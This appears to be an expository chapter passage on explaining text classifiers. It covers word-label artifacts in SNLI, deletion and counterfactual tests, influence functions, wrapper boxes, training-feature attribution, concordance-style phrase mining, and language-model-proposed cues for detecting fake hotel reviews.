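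Some evidence suggests that networks pick up these imbalances. Gardner and colleagues gave a network trained on SNLI one word at a time as its entire input. The predicted probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z for that label than for the words with the lowest. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was only 2 points. A one-word input is very unnatural, as they acknowledge, and a network may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

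Experiments with full inputs give more mixed results. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained a model on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair. It got 70% of the labels right, against 91% for a model that read both sentences, so the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the label. They then rewrote the first sentence in 300 pairs to change the correct label. A model that relied only on the second sentence would have kept its old answers, but the full model got 76% to 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change. It got only 42% right for changes from neutral to entailment, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

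*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports a broader test on ten datasets. The test replaced one part of an input with the same part of another example, chosen at random, and counted how often the model changed its prediction. The correct answer after the swap should nearly always be one such as "neutral" or "no answer". On MNLI, a more varied relative of SNLI, a model that saw only the second sentence reached up to 62% accuracy, against 35% for always guessing the most common label. Models trained on the full pairs changed their predictions only 47% to 82% of the time. In SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, the questions alone were even more predictive of the label, yet models trained on the full inputs changed their answers at least 97% of the time when given the wrong passage. Models were thus more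 attentive on the dataset with the stronger correlation. This test concerns whole sentences and passages, not single words, and a model could pass it by checking whether the two parts have words in common.

Evening out the label distributions does not reliably change the model, either. Serrano and colleagues reweighted training examples to bring the label distributions of thousands of words closer to even. In SNLI, the average gap from an even distribution fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points. But models trained on the reweighted data were still significantly more accurate on examples with the usual label for their words than on examples with an unusual one. One possible reason is that reweighting made the label distributions of word pairs less even. The average gap for a sample of pairs rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points, and a network that uses word pairs can recover much of the label information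 removed from single words.

Finding out whether a model uses a word requires changing only that word and checking whether the prediction changes. In the "great price" example, deleting "price" from a review that contains both words raises the model's probability of a positive label from 80% to about 88%. The test correctly shows that "price" lowers this probability, whereas the pie chart suggested that it raises it. With neural networks, people usually replace the word with a blank token. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which studies models that detect dementia from transcripts, masks the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, measures the change in the predicted probability, and then restores the tokens to see whether the prediction recovers.

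Deleting a word can understate how much a model relies on it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a network on movie reviews, some of which contain a rating such as "8/10", and tested it on 100 reviews with ratings. Removing the rating changed only 9% of the predictions, presumably because the rest of the review usually expressed the same opinion. Inverting the rating, so that an 8 became a 2, changed 34%, and giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed 38%.

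Deletion can also mislead in the other direction if, as Borisov and Kasneci warn, the model behaves oddly because of the gap in the text. Elazar and colleagues therefore replace the deleted content with real text from another example. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a method called ROAR instead retrains the model on inputs with the content removed.

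The accuracy a model loses when it is retrained without a word, however, measures what that word contributes that other words can't replace. Suppose a classifier relies heavily on "refund", and unhappy customers who write "refund" nearly always write "return" too. Masking "refund" in the trained model would change many predictions, but a model retrained without it could rely on "return" instead and do just as well. A word can therefore be important to one trained model even if the task can be done without it. Qu and colleagues used only words whose omission from a logistic regression significantly lowered its performance, which is stronger evidence that a word matters than a skewed label distribution.

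Even a clean test doesn't show whether the model should use the word. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should make no difference, from sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should reverse the label. If replacing "Spielberg" with another director changes the prediction, something is wrong. But Joshi and colleagues point out that the model is probably working correctly if its prediction changes when "not" is replaced. For "problems", the tester has to know whether the review contained "no problems" or "nothing but problems" before deciding whether the prediction should change.

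## Which training examples should be shown?

To learn how people use a word, a reader needs to see training examples that contain it, as well as its label distribution. A common word might appear in 4,000 reviews, which is too many to read, so someone has to choose a few. The best choice depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Examples shown | Question they answer |
|---|---|
| Random examples that contain the word | How do people use this word in the training data? |
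| Nearest neighbors | Which training texts look most like this text to the model? |
| Prototypes | What is typical of this group of texts? |
| Influential examples | Which training texts, if removed, would change this prediction? |

Random sampling picks from the training examples that contain the word. Neighbor and influence methods usually pick examples for their relation to one particular text, so those examples may not contain the word that puzzled the reader.

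### Equal numbers from each label

For each word, Qu and colleagues randomly chose 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews that contained it. Taking equal numbers ensures that the reader sees how both happy and unhappy customers use the word. If 98% of the reviews with a word were positive, 50 reviews drawn without regard to their labels would include no negative ones about 36% of the time.

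However, showing equal numbers of positive and negative reviews hides which are more common. A word with a positive share of 70% and a word with a share of 30% both get 25 reviews of each kind. Readers may learn from these why a word could predict either label but still not know which one it does predict. People who had only these examples did not judge the words' sentiment significantly better than people who had no tools. They also gave fewer extreme ratings, which Qu and colleagues suggest may be because they saw similar amounts of evidence for both labels. People did better when they also had the label distribution.

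Drawing examples in proportion to the labels would solve only part of the problem, because a small sample can misrepresent the proportions. If 70% of the reviews containing a word are positive, a random sample of 10 of them will lack a positive majority about 15% of the time. It is safer to state the percentage and use the examples to illustrate each way the word is used.

### Neighbors and prototypes

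A neural network turns a text into a list of numbers, called the text's representation, and then turns that list into a prediction. The nearest neighbors of a text are the training texts whose representations are closest to its own. Two reviews can be neighbors without sharing a word, as "no problems" and "works perfectly" might be. Nearest neighbors are therefore useful for explaining a prediction about a whole review, but less useful for explaining a single word, unless the search covers only reviews that contain that word.

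A prototype stands for a group of training examples. One way to find prototypes is to sort the examples into clusters with similar representations and average the representations in each cluster. This average is a list of numbers that may not match any real review, so an interface has to show actual reviews whose representations are close to it. Prototypes give a quick impression of what is typical, but they leave out rare uses of a word.

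### How to estimate influence

Being similar to a text is different from having affected its prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how a prediction would change if a training example had been missing. Retraining the model once for every example would answer this directly but would take far too long. They use a formula from statistics instead:

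I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Here z is a training example, z_test is the example whose prediction needs explaining, and θ̂ stands for the trained parameters, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It gives the rate at which that loss changes with each parameter.
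- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ̂. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, and by the minus sign gives the shift in the parameters when z receives more weight. The shift is larger in directions that the other training examples constrain only weakly.
- ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ translates this shift into a change in the loss on the test example.

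The result is the rate at which the test loss changes as z gains weight. Removing one of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n. In this version, a positive score means the training example is harmful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text and reverses the sign, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence.

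Take an invented logistic regression with a single coefficient, for "problems", and no constant b. Ten reviews contain the word once each, and seven of them are positive. Training sets the coefficient to log(7/3), or 0.85, so the model gives any review with the word a 70% probability of being positive. For a new positive review that contains "problems", removing one training review has these effects:

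| Review removed | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | +0.043 | +0.049 |
| One negative | −0.100 | −0.105 |

The estimates are close even with ten reviews. A negative review matters more than twice as much as a positive one because the model gave the negative label a probability of only 30%, which makes that review's gradient larger.

Now suppose that 4,000 reviews contain the word, again with 70% positive. Removing a negative review raises the coefficient by only about 0.0008. All 1,200 negative reviews have the same influence, so the scores can't be used to choose which to show. In a model with thousands of words the scores would differ, but only because of the other words in each review. Influence on a single prediction is therefore a poor guide to why a common word has its coefficient. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to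 Data Attribution* (2026) scores subsets of training examples, which suits this case better, although a subset of a thousand reviews is still too much to read.

Influence is more informative when a pattern depends on a few examples. Koh and Liang took training data on about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. They then trained a logistic regression to predict readmission, and it misclassified many children in the test data. The problem was hard to see from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated the influence of each training example on the prediction for a misclassified child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

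Influential examples also tend to be unusual, since a high training loss increases influence. This makes them useful for finding errors. When Koh and Liang reversed the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, checking emails in order of influence uncovered the wrong labels faster than checking them at random or by highest loss. But the same ranking is a poor guide to how customers normally use "problems".

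Nearest neighbors can miss influential examples. In a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, many training images of 7s harmed the prediction for another 7. In a deep network that distinguished dogs from fish, some of the most helpful training images for recognizing a fish were pictures of dogs. Such examples may correctly show what influenced a prediction, but most people would be left wondering why they had that influence.

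### Why deep networks make influence costly and unstable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. To avoid building it, Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and each test example's gradient through repeated calculations that take less compute, then combine that product with the gradient of every training example.

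The more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients nearly meets this assumption, and for such a model Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Neural network training usually stops before a minimum, and the loss can be flat or curve downward in some directions, where H⁻¹ may not exist or may give misleading results. A common fix, called damping, adds a constant to the diagonal of H. With damping, Koh and Liang's estimates for a neural network correlated at 0.86 with the actual changes. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the finished model instead of starting again.

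*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such repairs changed what the score measures, so that it no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. That effect is itself hard to measure, because two networks trained on the same data can make different predictions if they began with different random parameters or processed the examples in a different order. This difference can be larger than the effect of removing one example, so a fair check has to average over many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a check for just 50 removed examples. It took 2,550 runs, because a network was trained from each of 50 random starting points on the complete dataset and on each of 50 reduced datasets.

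### What has improved since 2025

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, deal with the randomness by asking how one specific model would have turned out with different data but the same starting parameters and example order. Differences between runs then come only from the data. Their method also doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It works backward through every training step to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have changed the final prediction.

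To test the result, they repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. For a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For an existing language model with two billion parameters that they fine-tuned (trained further), it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Removing larger portions, such as 20%, made the predictions less accurate.

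Achieving this accuracy takes three to five times as much compute for each explained prediction as training the model. The method also needs training to be smooth, so that small changes in the data have small and regular effects. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies the method to models as they acquire a capability, likewise finds that the method's validity depends on the training recipe.

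Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to explain many predictions. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of predictions, so they choose informative mixtures and reconstruct the separate scores from them. For 500 photographs, exact scores need 500 passes and reached a correlation of 0.91. The best approximation reached 0.45 with 100 passes and 0.34 with 50. On a small language model, the corresponding figures were above 0.99, 0.55 and 0.39. Exact influence can now be computed for some deep networks, but approximating it with fewer passes is still much less accurate. These correlations also come from removing training examples at random, whereas an explanation shows only the few examples with the highest scores.

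A correct influence score does not guarantee that the example contains the feature. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction, then checked whether influence scores recovered those sentences. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples contained the construction. For reflexives, such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although many of the others were related sentences, such as "the boy hurt his knee". BM25, a standard keyword search, found a reflexive every time. A reader who wants examples that contain a feature may do better to search for it.

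According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), keyword search does better than influence methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. The paper also cites evidence that simple similarity does as well as influence functions for text classification.

### Wrapper boxes

Estimating influence is difficult because nothing in a trained network records which examples led to a prediction. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, avoid the problem by replacing the network's last step. They train the network as usual, store its representation of every training text, and fit a simpler classifier to those representations. This classifier, the wrapper box, then makes the predictions. They tried three kinds:

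- A nearest-neighbor classifier predicts the most common label among the k training texts closest to the new one, so those k texts are the explanation.
- A decision tree sorts texts through a series of yes-or-no rules on the representation and predicts the most common label among the training texts that end up in the same place.
- A clustering method called L-means finds the closest cluster center and predicts that cluster's label. Its centers serve as simple prototypes.

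Su and colleagues tested the wrappers with three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The nearest-neighbor wrappers were between 0.8 percentage points less accurate and 1.0 points more accurate than the original networks. L-means was at most 2.8 points less accurate. The kind of errors can change without much change in accuracy. With one model, the decision tree caught about 62% of toxic statements, down from 74%.

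The explanations are exact for the wrapper, whose predictions can differ from the original network's. They are complete only if the interface shows every training text used in the prediction, which with L-means could be thousands. Su and colleagues suggest that an interface showing fewer neighbors than the classifier used could pick ones whose majority label matches the prediction. This keeps the explanation from contradicting the prediction, but it may hide how close the vote was.

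They also searched for sets of training texts whose removal would reverse a prediction. Using nearest neighbors, they always found one, and the median size was 211 texts for toxicity and about 78 for sentence pairs. With L-means, the median sizes were 6,377 and 140,523 texts. A method that uses influence functions with logistic regression succeeded for 27% of the toxicity predictions and fewer than 1% of the sentence pairs, but it was designed for tasks with two labels, and the sentence-pair task has three.

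In these tests, removing a text affected only the wrapper. The network had already learned its representations from all the training texts, including the removed ones, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for this. The wrapper therefore explains the last step exactly, but not how the training data shaped the representations.

### Highlighting what made an example influential

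A reader who receives ten long influential reviews still has to work out what they have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed training-feature attribution to do part of this work. It finds influential training examples and then highlights the words in them that made them influential. They designed it to find artifacts, and recommend four steps:

1. Assemble a validation set of labeled examples that the model did not train on, preferably including difficult ones.
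2. For each validation example, find the influential training examples and score their words. One way to score a word is to calculate how much the influence would change with a small change in the word's representation.
3. Look for words or patterns that keep recurring across the validation set.
4. Change the suspicious words or patterns in the validation examples and check whether the predictions change.

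They found influential examples using either similarity between representations or relative influence, a variant of influence functions. They considered only the last layer of the network because full influence functions take so much computation. The network was BERT in every experiment.

The method has three variants, which differ in how they present the results. The heatmap colors the words in the most and least influential examples so a person can look for patterns that no single word captures. The token count takes the highest-scoring word from each of these examples and ranks the words by how often they come up. The discriminator is a small logistic regression trained to tell the most influential examples from the least influential ones by their words. Words with large coefficients in the regression are associated with influence.

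#### Movie ratings and shared words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues first looked for artifacts they already knew about, starting with the numerical ratings in movie reviews. They had trained the network on 5,000 reviews, and applied each method to its predictions for the 100 test reviews with ratings. A method succeeded on a review if a number from 1 to 10 was among its top five words.

| Method | Success rate |
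|---|---|
| Highlighting words in the review itself | 64–78% |
| Influential examples, with all their words counted equally | 0% |
| Training-feature attribution, six versions | 48–99% |

The best versions did better than ordinary highlighting, but two of the six did worse than both forms of it. One was the discriminator with relative influence, at 48%, even though the discriminator with similarity was the most successful version. Someone who doesn't know the artifact in advance has no obvious way to pick the right version.

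Next they tested a pattern that doesn't depend on a particular word. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another often answer "yes" when both contain the same words. For instance, they may predict that "the banker is in a tall building" implies "the banker is tall". In the test data, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, so highlighting the input could not reveal the pattern, but in the training data only some words appeared in both. The top word was a shared one in 72% to 81% of cases with similarity, which takes less compute, compared with 38% to 40% with relative influence and 17% for a random word.

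#### Toxic tweets and yes-or-no questions

They then looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. One model classified tweets as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. The researchers read the training tweets that were influential for its mistakes and noticed nothing unusual. After they excluded words on a list of hate speech terms, ordinary highlighting picked out "you", "the" and four punctuation marks or symbols, while training-feature attribution picked out "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

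To check these candidates, they replaced each one with a blank token in the tweets that contained it. Removing "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions, "you" 13.6%, "the" 12.7%, "is" 12.5%, "!" 7.6% and "trash" 5.0%. Removing a random token changed 1.8% on average. The model relied on these words more than on most others, but the check supports both methods, since removing the words found only by ordinary highlighting changed 7% to 13% of predictions. The main advantage of training-feature attribution was finding "white".

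The check can't establish that "white" is an artifact, either. "White trash" is an insult, so the word may be valid evidence for the model's prediction in some tweets. Readers would need to see the surrounding words to tell.

The last case study used BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. When the model wrongly answered "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training example was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" The two questions have the same form but unrelated subjects. For half of the test questions containing "same", that word had one of the discriminator's ten largest coefficients.

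Pezeshkpour and colleagues then rephrased such questions. Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it changed 10% of the predictions. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should always reverse the answer, but it reversed only 23% of them. The predictions evidently did not follow the meaning of the question. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that this does not quite fit their definition of an artifact, because the form of the question was not associated with a particular label.

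#### A test with nine people

Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning tried to find artifacts that the researchers had planted in movie reviews. One kind was a set of six neutral adjectives, including "cinematic" and "mysterious", inserted into positive training reviews. The others were common first names and gendered pronouns. These words no longer indicated the label in the test reviews, so the model made mistakes.

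Each student completed three tasks, each with a different method and a different kind of artifact. In every task, they received explanations for ten misclassified reviews and could test the model on their own texts.

| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the input | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
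| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who had only influential examples gave up early. Even in a small group, that is a good reason not to show people long examples without guidance. The advantage of training-feature attribution over ordinary highlighting is much less certain. With nine people, a difference of 15 percentage points is less than one and a half complete tasks. The students also spent more time and tried more texts with the combined method, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra testing. And they knew they were looking for individual words that went with a label, which someone investigating a real model may not know.

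The method's biggest limitation, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge, is that it needs validation data that exposes the artifact. They could find the movie ratings so easily because every test review had one. If few validation examples contain the artifact, the method has little to trace back. If the validation data comes from the same source as the training data, the artifact may still lead to correct predictions, so someone who looks only at the model's mistakes could miss it.

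Highlighting can also mark only the words that the model receives. In Qu and colleagues' classifiers, it could mark "problems" in a positive training review, but probably not the "no" before it.

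## How can the typical uses of a word be found and summarized?

Whole reviews are slow to read, and most of each review has nothing to do with the puzzling word. Linguists have an old way of cutting the rest away. A concordance lists every occurrence of a word in a body of text, with a little context on each side. Around 1230, Hugh of Saint-Cher and a team of friars compiled one for the Latin Bible. Modern software puts the word in the middle of each line so that readers can scan down the column. For "minutes", a few lines might look like this (the reviews are invented):

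| Label | Before | Word | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | It only took 5 | minutes | to install and works great |
| Positive | had it running in ten | minutes | without any tools |
| Negative | the dog broke it within | minutes | of opening the box |
| Negative | spent forty | minutes | on hold with customer service |

A list of frequent words shows which words recur in a collection, while a concordance shows how people use them. In financial texts, for example, the Arabic word for "pressures" can refer to costs, liquidity, supply or public criticism (*Arabic Financial NLP*, 2026). Researchers choose how much context to include. According to *TACOMORE* (2024), linguists who count a word's neighbors often look three or five words to either side, and their concordance lines run from five words to 150 characters on each side.

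A concordance can be hard to read because it can run to several thousand lines (*Computational linguistics and Natural Language Processing*, 2022). Sorting the lines by the word after the search term groups similar uses, but someone still has to read them. Word Trees save space by drawing the lines as a branching diagram, but they show the text on only one side of the search term. A tree for "minutes" could show "minutes to install" or "took 5 minutes", but not "5 minutes to install".

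### Mining short phrases

Qu and colleagues automated the reading for their Amazon reviews. For a given word and label, their contextual pattern mining algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect every training review that has the label and contains the word.
2. In each review, form longer and longer phrases around the word, with at most five words on either side.
3. Score each phrase with BART, the language model that they also used to find surprising words. Keep the shortest phrase to which BART gives a probability above 0.8 for the label. If no phrase passes, the review contributes nothing.
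4. From all the phrases kept, choose a few that are frequent and differ in meaning. The interface showed up to five for each label.

BART can score phrases as positive or negative without any training on reviews, which makes it a "zero-shot" classifier. For each label, it estimates whether a statement that the phrase has that label follows from the phrase itself. The two probabilities add up to 1, so a phrase that leans neither way gets about 0.5 for each.

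Take the first review in the concordance, "It only took 5 minutes to install and works great". With invented scores, the search for a positive phrase might go like this:

| Length | Phrases | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | "5 minutes", "minutes to" | 0.52 |
| 3 words | "took 5 minutes", "5 minutes to", "minutes to install" | 0.71 |
| 4 words | "only took 5 minutes", "took 5 minutes to", "5 minutes to install", "minutes to install and" | 0.86 |

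If "5 minutes to install" is the phrase that scores 0.86, the algorithm keeps it and stops before reaching "works great". It prefers short phrases because a word unrelated to "minutes", such as "great", could make a longer phrase pass. This can still happen in "Charged it for 20 minutes, works great", where the shortest phrase to pass could well be "minutes, works great". But such phrases are usually rare, so the last step should drop most of them.

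A single occurrence has up to 35 phrases longer than the word itself, because there are six choices (zero to five words) on each side. A word in 4,000 reviews could therefore have 140,000 phrases to score. This is practical for a few hundred puzzling words but takes a lot of computation for a whole vocabulary.

### Choosing phrases that differ

The most frequent phrases are often near-copies of one another. A list with "5 minutes to install", "10 minutes to install" and "15 minutes to install" would use up three of the five places on one idea. Qu and colleagues took their solution from maximal marginal relevance, a method that Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, devised for search engines. It builds a list one document at a time, and the next document is always

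argmax over dᵢ in R∖S of [λ · Sim₁(dᵢ, q) − (1 − λ) · max over dⱼ in S of Sim₂(dᵢ, dⱼ)].

Here q is the search query, R is the set of documents that the search engine found, and S is the set of documents already on the list. Sim₁ measures how well a document matches the query, and Sim₂ measures how similar two documents are. A document scores higher the more relevant it is, and lower the more it resembles its closest match on the list. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, from an ordinary ranking by relevance at λ = 1 to a ranking based only on difference from the listed documents at λ = 0.

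Qu and colleagues replace relevance with frequency. They pick the most frequent phrase first, then repeatedly add phrases that are frequent and unlike those already chosen. To compare two phrases, they measure the angle between the representations that a language model gives them. They do not give a formula or a weight for this step, but the original formula shows how much the weight can matter. Suppose that "5 minutes to install" is already on the list, and that frequency is measured relative to it (again with invented numbers):

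| Candidate | Frequency | Similarity to first phrase | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10 minutes to install" | 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| "installs in minutes" | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| "charges in minutes" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

At λ = 0.5, the next phrase is "charges in minutes", which tells the reader something new. At λ = 0.8, it is "10 minutes to install". Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting near 0.3 to survey a subject and moving to about 0.7 to focus on one part of it. In their pilot study, four of five undergraduates chose the varied ranking for a search task. *Vector Retrieval with Similarity and Diversity* (2024) warns that a good λ is hard to choose, particularly for long representations, because the effect of changing it becomes less predictable.

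Because the algorithm skips near-copies to keep the list varied, the list doesn't show how common each kind of use is. Counting exact phrases can also hide a common use. If customers describe quick installation in fifty different ways, each phrase is rare, while a stock expression shows up as one frequent phrase. Repeated text can inflate a count. *Arabic Financial NLP* distinguishes sixty occurrences in one institution's reprinted statement from sixty spread across many institutions. In product reviews, someone who posts the same text under several listings could have the same effect.

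### Plausible by construction

BART's role in the third step deserves some suspicion. BART stands in for human intuition and has no part in the classifier that needs explaining. It throws away any phrase that does not already sound positive or negative, so readers see only phrases that are likely to convince them. (Qu and colleagues checked BART's scores against people's guesses for single words, but not for phrases.)

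This makes the patterns easy to understand, and people judged words' sentiment better with them than with no tools. But it also means that a convincing phrase is poor evidence of a link between the word and the label. Suppose "box" has no such link and occurs in 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews. Positive reviews contain a lot of praise, and some of it will fall within five words of "box". The algorithm would probably return "love this box" for the positive label and "box was crushed" for the negative one, and either phrase could convince a reader that "box" is linked to that label.

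Counting each phrase in both positive and negative reviews would help identify the phrases that explain the coefficient. "5 minutes to install" would be a good candidate if it occurred in 300 positive reviews and 20 negative ones, but it would explain nothing if it occurred in 300 of each. The algorithm looks for positive phrases only in positive reviews, so it can't distinguish these cases. One version of the interface did show how many reviews went with each pattern, which at least separates common phrases from rare ones.

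The filter may also discard the most important uses. "Took about 20 minutes" could be common in positive reviews and still score below 0.8. If 2,800 positive reviews contain "minutes" and the five patterns on screen come from 400 of them, the reader learns nothing about the other 86%. The loss is worst when the phrase is as puzzling as the word. For example, an unhappy customer may write that a part was "supposed to fit my truck", which sounds neutral or even positive out of context. BART would probably not classify this phrase as negative, for the same reason that people find "fit" surprising.

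The filter has the opposite weakness on the side that people already expect, where it accepts too much. The negative patterns that Qu and colleagues print for "problems" are "problems with" and "problems since", which add almost nothing to the word. BART presumably scores "problems" as so negative that a pattern with nearly any neighboring word passes the filter. A positive pattern needs enough context to reverse that score, so the algorithm returns "no more problems". For a word like this, the algorithm works best on the unexpected side, where readers most need an explanation.

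### From words to writing habits

A phrase of eleven words cannot show that fake hotel reviews name the city more often than real ones. People's intuitions about fake reviews are also little help. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), unaided participants correctly told fake hotel reviews from genuine ones 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. For hotel reviews, Qu and colleagues therefore ask language models to propose the habit, which they call a phenomenon, behind a set of words, and then test the proposals on data. Automated descriptions of the hidden features in neural networks use a similar method.

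They split the 1,600 Chicago reviews described earlier into ten parts and trained ten logistic regressions, leaving out a different part each time. The classifiers averaged an F1 score of 0.88 on the parts left out. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value of either pulls it down. Precision is the share of reviews flagged as fake that are fake, and recall is the share of fake reviews that are flagged.

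From each classifier they took the 25 strongest words for each label, and kept only the words that made the list all ten times. This left 30 stable words, 16 for genuine reviews and 14 for fake ones. They gave all 30 to a language model, told it which label the words predicted, and asked for language phenomena or psychological patterns related to them. They did this with four models and merged the answers into nine phenomena, including these:

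| Words | Label | Proposed phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| small, large, quiet, bathroom, floor, breakfast | Genuine | Verifiable adjectives and specific room features |
| location, street, river, michigan | Genuine | Concrete geographic references and landmarks |
| hotel, chicago, millennium | Fake | Generic category terms and prominent place or brand names |
| seemed, recently, definitely | Fake | Expressions of certainty or vague references to time |
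| food, towels | Fake | Desirable amenities without specific details |

There is no list of correct answers to check such proposals against. Qu and colleagues reasoned that real phenomena should help a language model spot fake reviews, while invented ones should mislead it. So they had each model classify the Chicago reviews twice, once without help and once with the phenomena, but not the 30 words, in its instructions.

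| Model | F1 without | F1 with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.58 | 65.1% | 67.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 66.9% | 69.6% |
| Nova Pro | 0.30 | 0.41 | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.55 | 63.9% | 66.0% |

All four models improved, but the F1 scores make the improvement look larger than it is. Without help, the models rarely called a review fake. Haiku 4.5 caught 48% of the fakes and Nova Pro only 19%. With the phenomena, they flagged more reviews, so recall rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, while precision fell slightly for three of the four. Accuracy, which counts both labels equally, rose by only 2 to 5 points. The unaided models were all better than chance, with accuracy above 50%, although Qu and colleagues compare them to random guessing because their F1 averaged 0.48.

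Even with the phenomena, the best language model scored far below the logistic regression's 0.88. The comparison is uneven, because each logistic regression had learned from about 1,440 labeled reviews and the language models from none. All four language models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might apply the same advice better. Still, the nine sentences evidently contain only part of the information in the word counts.

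This first test is also partly circular, because it used the same 1,600 reviews that helped to select the 30 words. A word that was predictive by chance in this collection could have led to a phenomenon that was predictive by the same chance. Requiring each word to appear on all ten lists offers limited protection, because any two of the ten classifiers shared most of their training reviews.

### Do the words matter, or would any advice do?

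A further experiment with Haiku 4.5 gives partial evidence against the possibility that any list of warning signs would have raised F1 just by making the models less reluctant. Qu and colleagues had the model propose phenomena either from its general knowledge or from 30 genuine and 30 fake reviews chosen at random, and then classify the reviews with each list.

| Basis for the phenomena | Accuracy | F1 |
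|---|---|---|
| No phenomena | 66.9% | 0.59 |
| General knowledge | 59.9% | 0.57 |
| 60 sample reviews | 62.7% | 0.56 |
| 30 predictive words | 69.6% | 0.66 |

Haiku was worse at detecting fake reviews when it used its own general ideas about them than when it had no advice. The precision and recall imply that these ideas led it to flag about 710 reviews, compared with 620 when it had the phenomena based on words and 504 when it had nothing. But most of the additional reviews were genuine. So the gain from the word-based list came from something about its content. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, and it also suggests that a language model's plausible ideas about lying are of little use until someone ties them to data.

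The comparison favored the 30 words over the sample reviews, because the words summarize 1,600 labeled reviews and the sample contained 60. A model that could read all 1,600 reviews might find good phenomena without the words.

### Hotels in other cities

To find out whether the phenomena hold outside Chicago, Qu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. One classifier used words, one used the nine phenomena, and one used both.

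A classifier needs a number for how strongly a review shows each phenomenon. Qu and colleagues had Gemma-7b, an open language model, read an instruction to write a hotel review with that phenomenon. They then computed the probability that it would go on to produce the review in question:

P(r | p) = P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | p, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Here p is the instruction and w₁ to wₙ are the words of the review r. A review that fits p should be more probable under p than under a different instruction.

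| Features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 74.0% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Phenomena | 71.7% | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Both | 77.9% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The word classifier dropped from 0.88 in Chicago to 0.70 elsewhere, which fits the suspicion that some of its words were specific to Chicago. Qu and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that the phenomena transfer better than words. By accuracy, though, the phenomena alone did slightly worse than the words. They caught more fakes by flagging about 308 of the 480 reviews. Adding the phenomena to the words is a more convincing improvement because it raised accuracy, precision and recall. The combination classified 19 more reviews correctly than the words alone, but with 480 reviews each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the gain could easily be smaller or larger in another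 sample.

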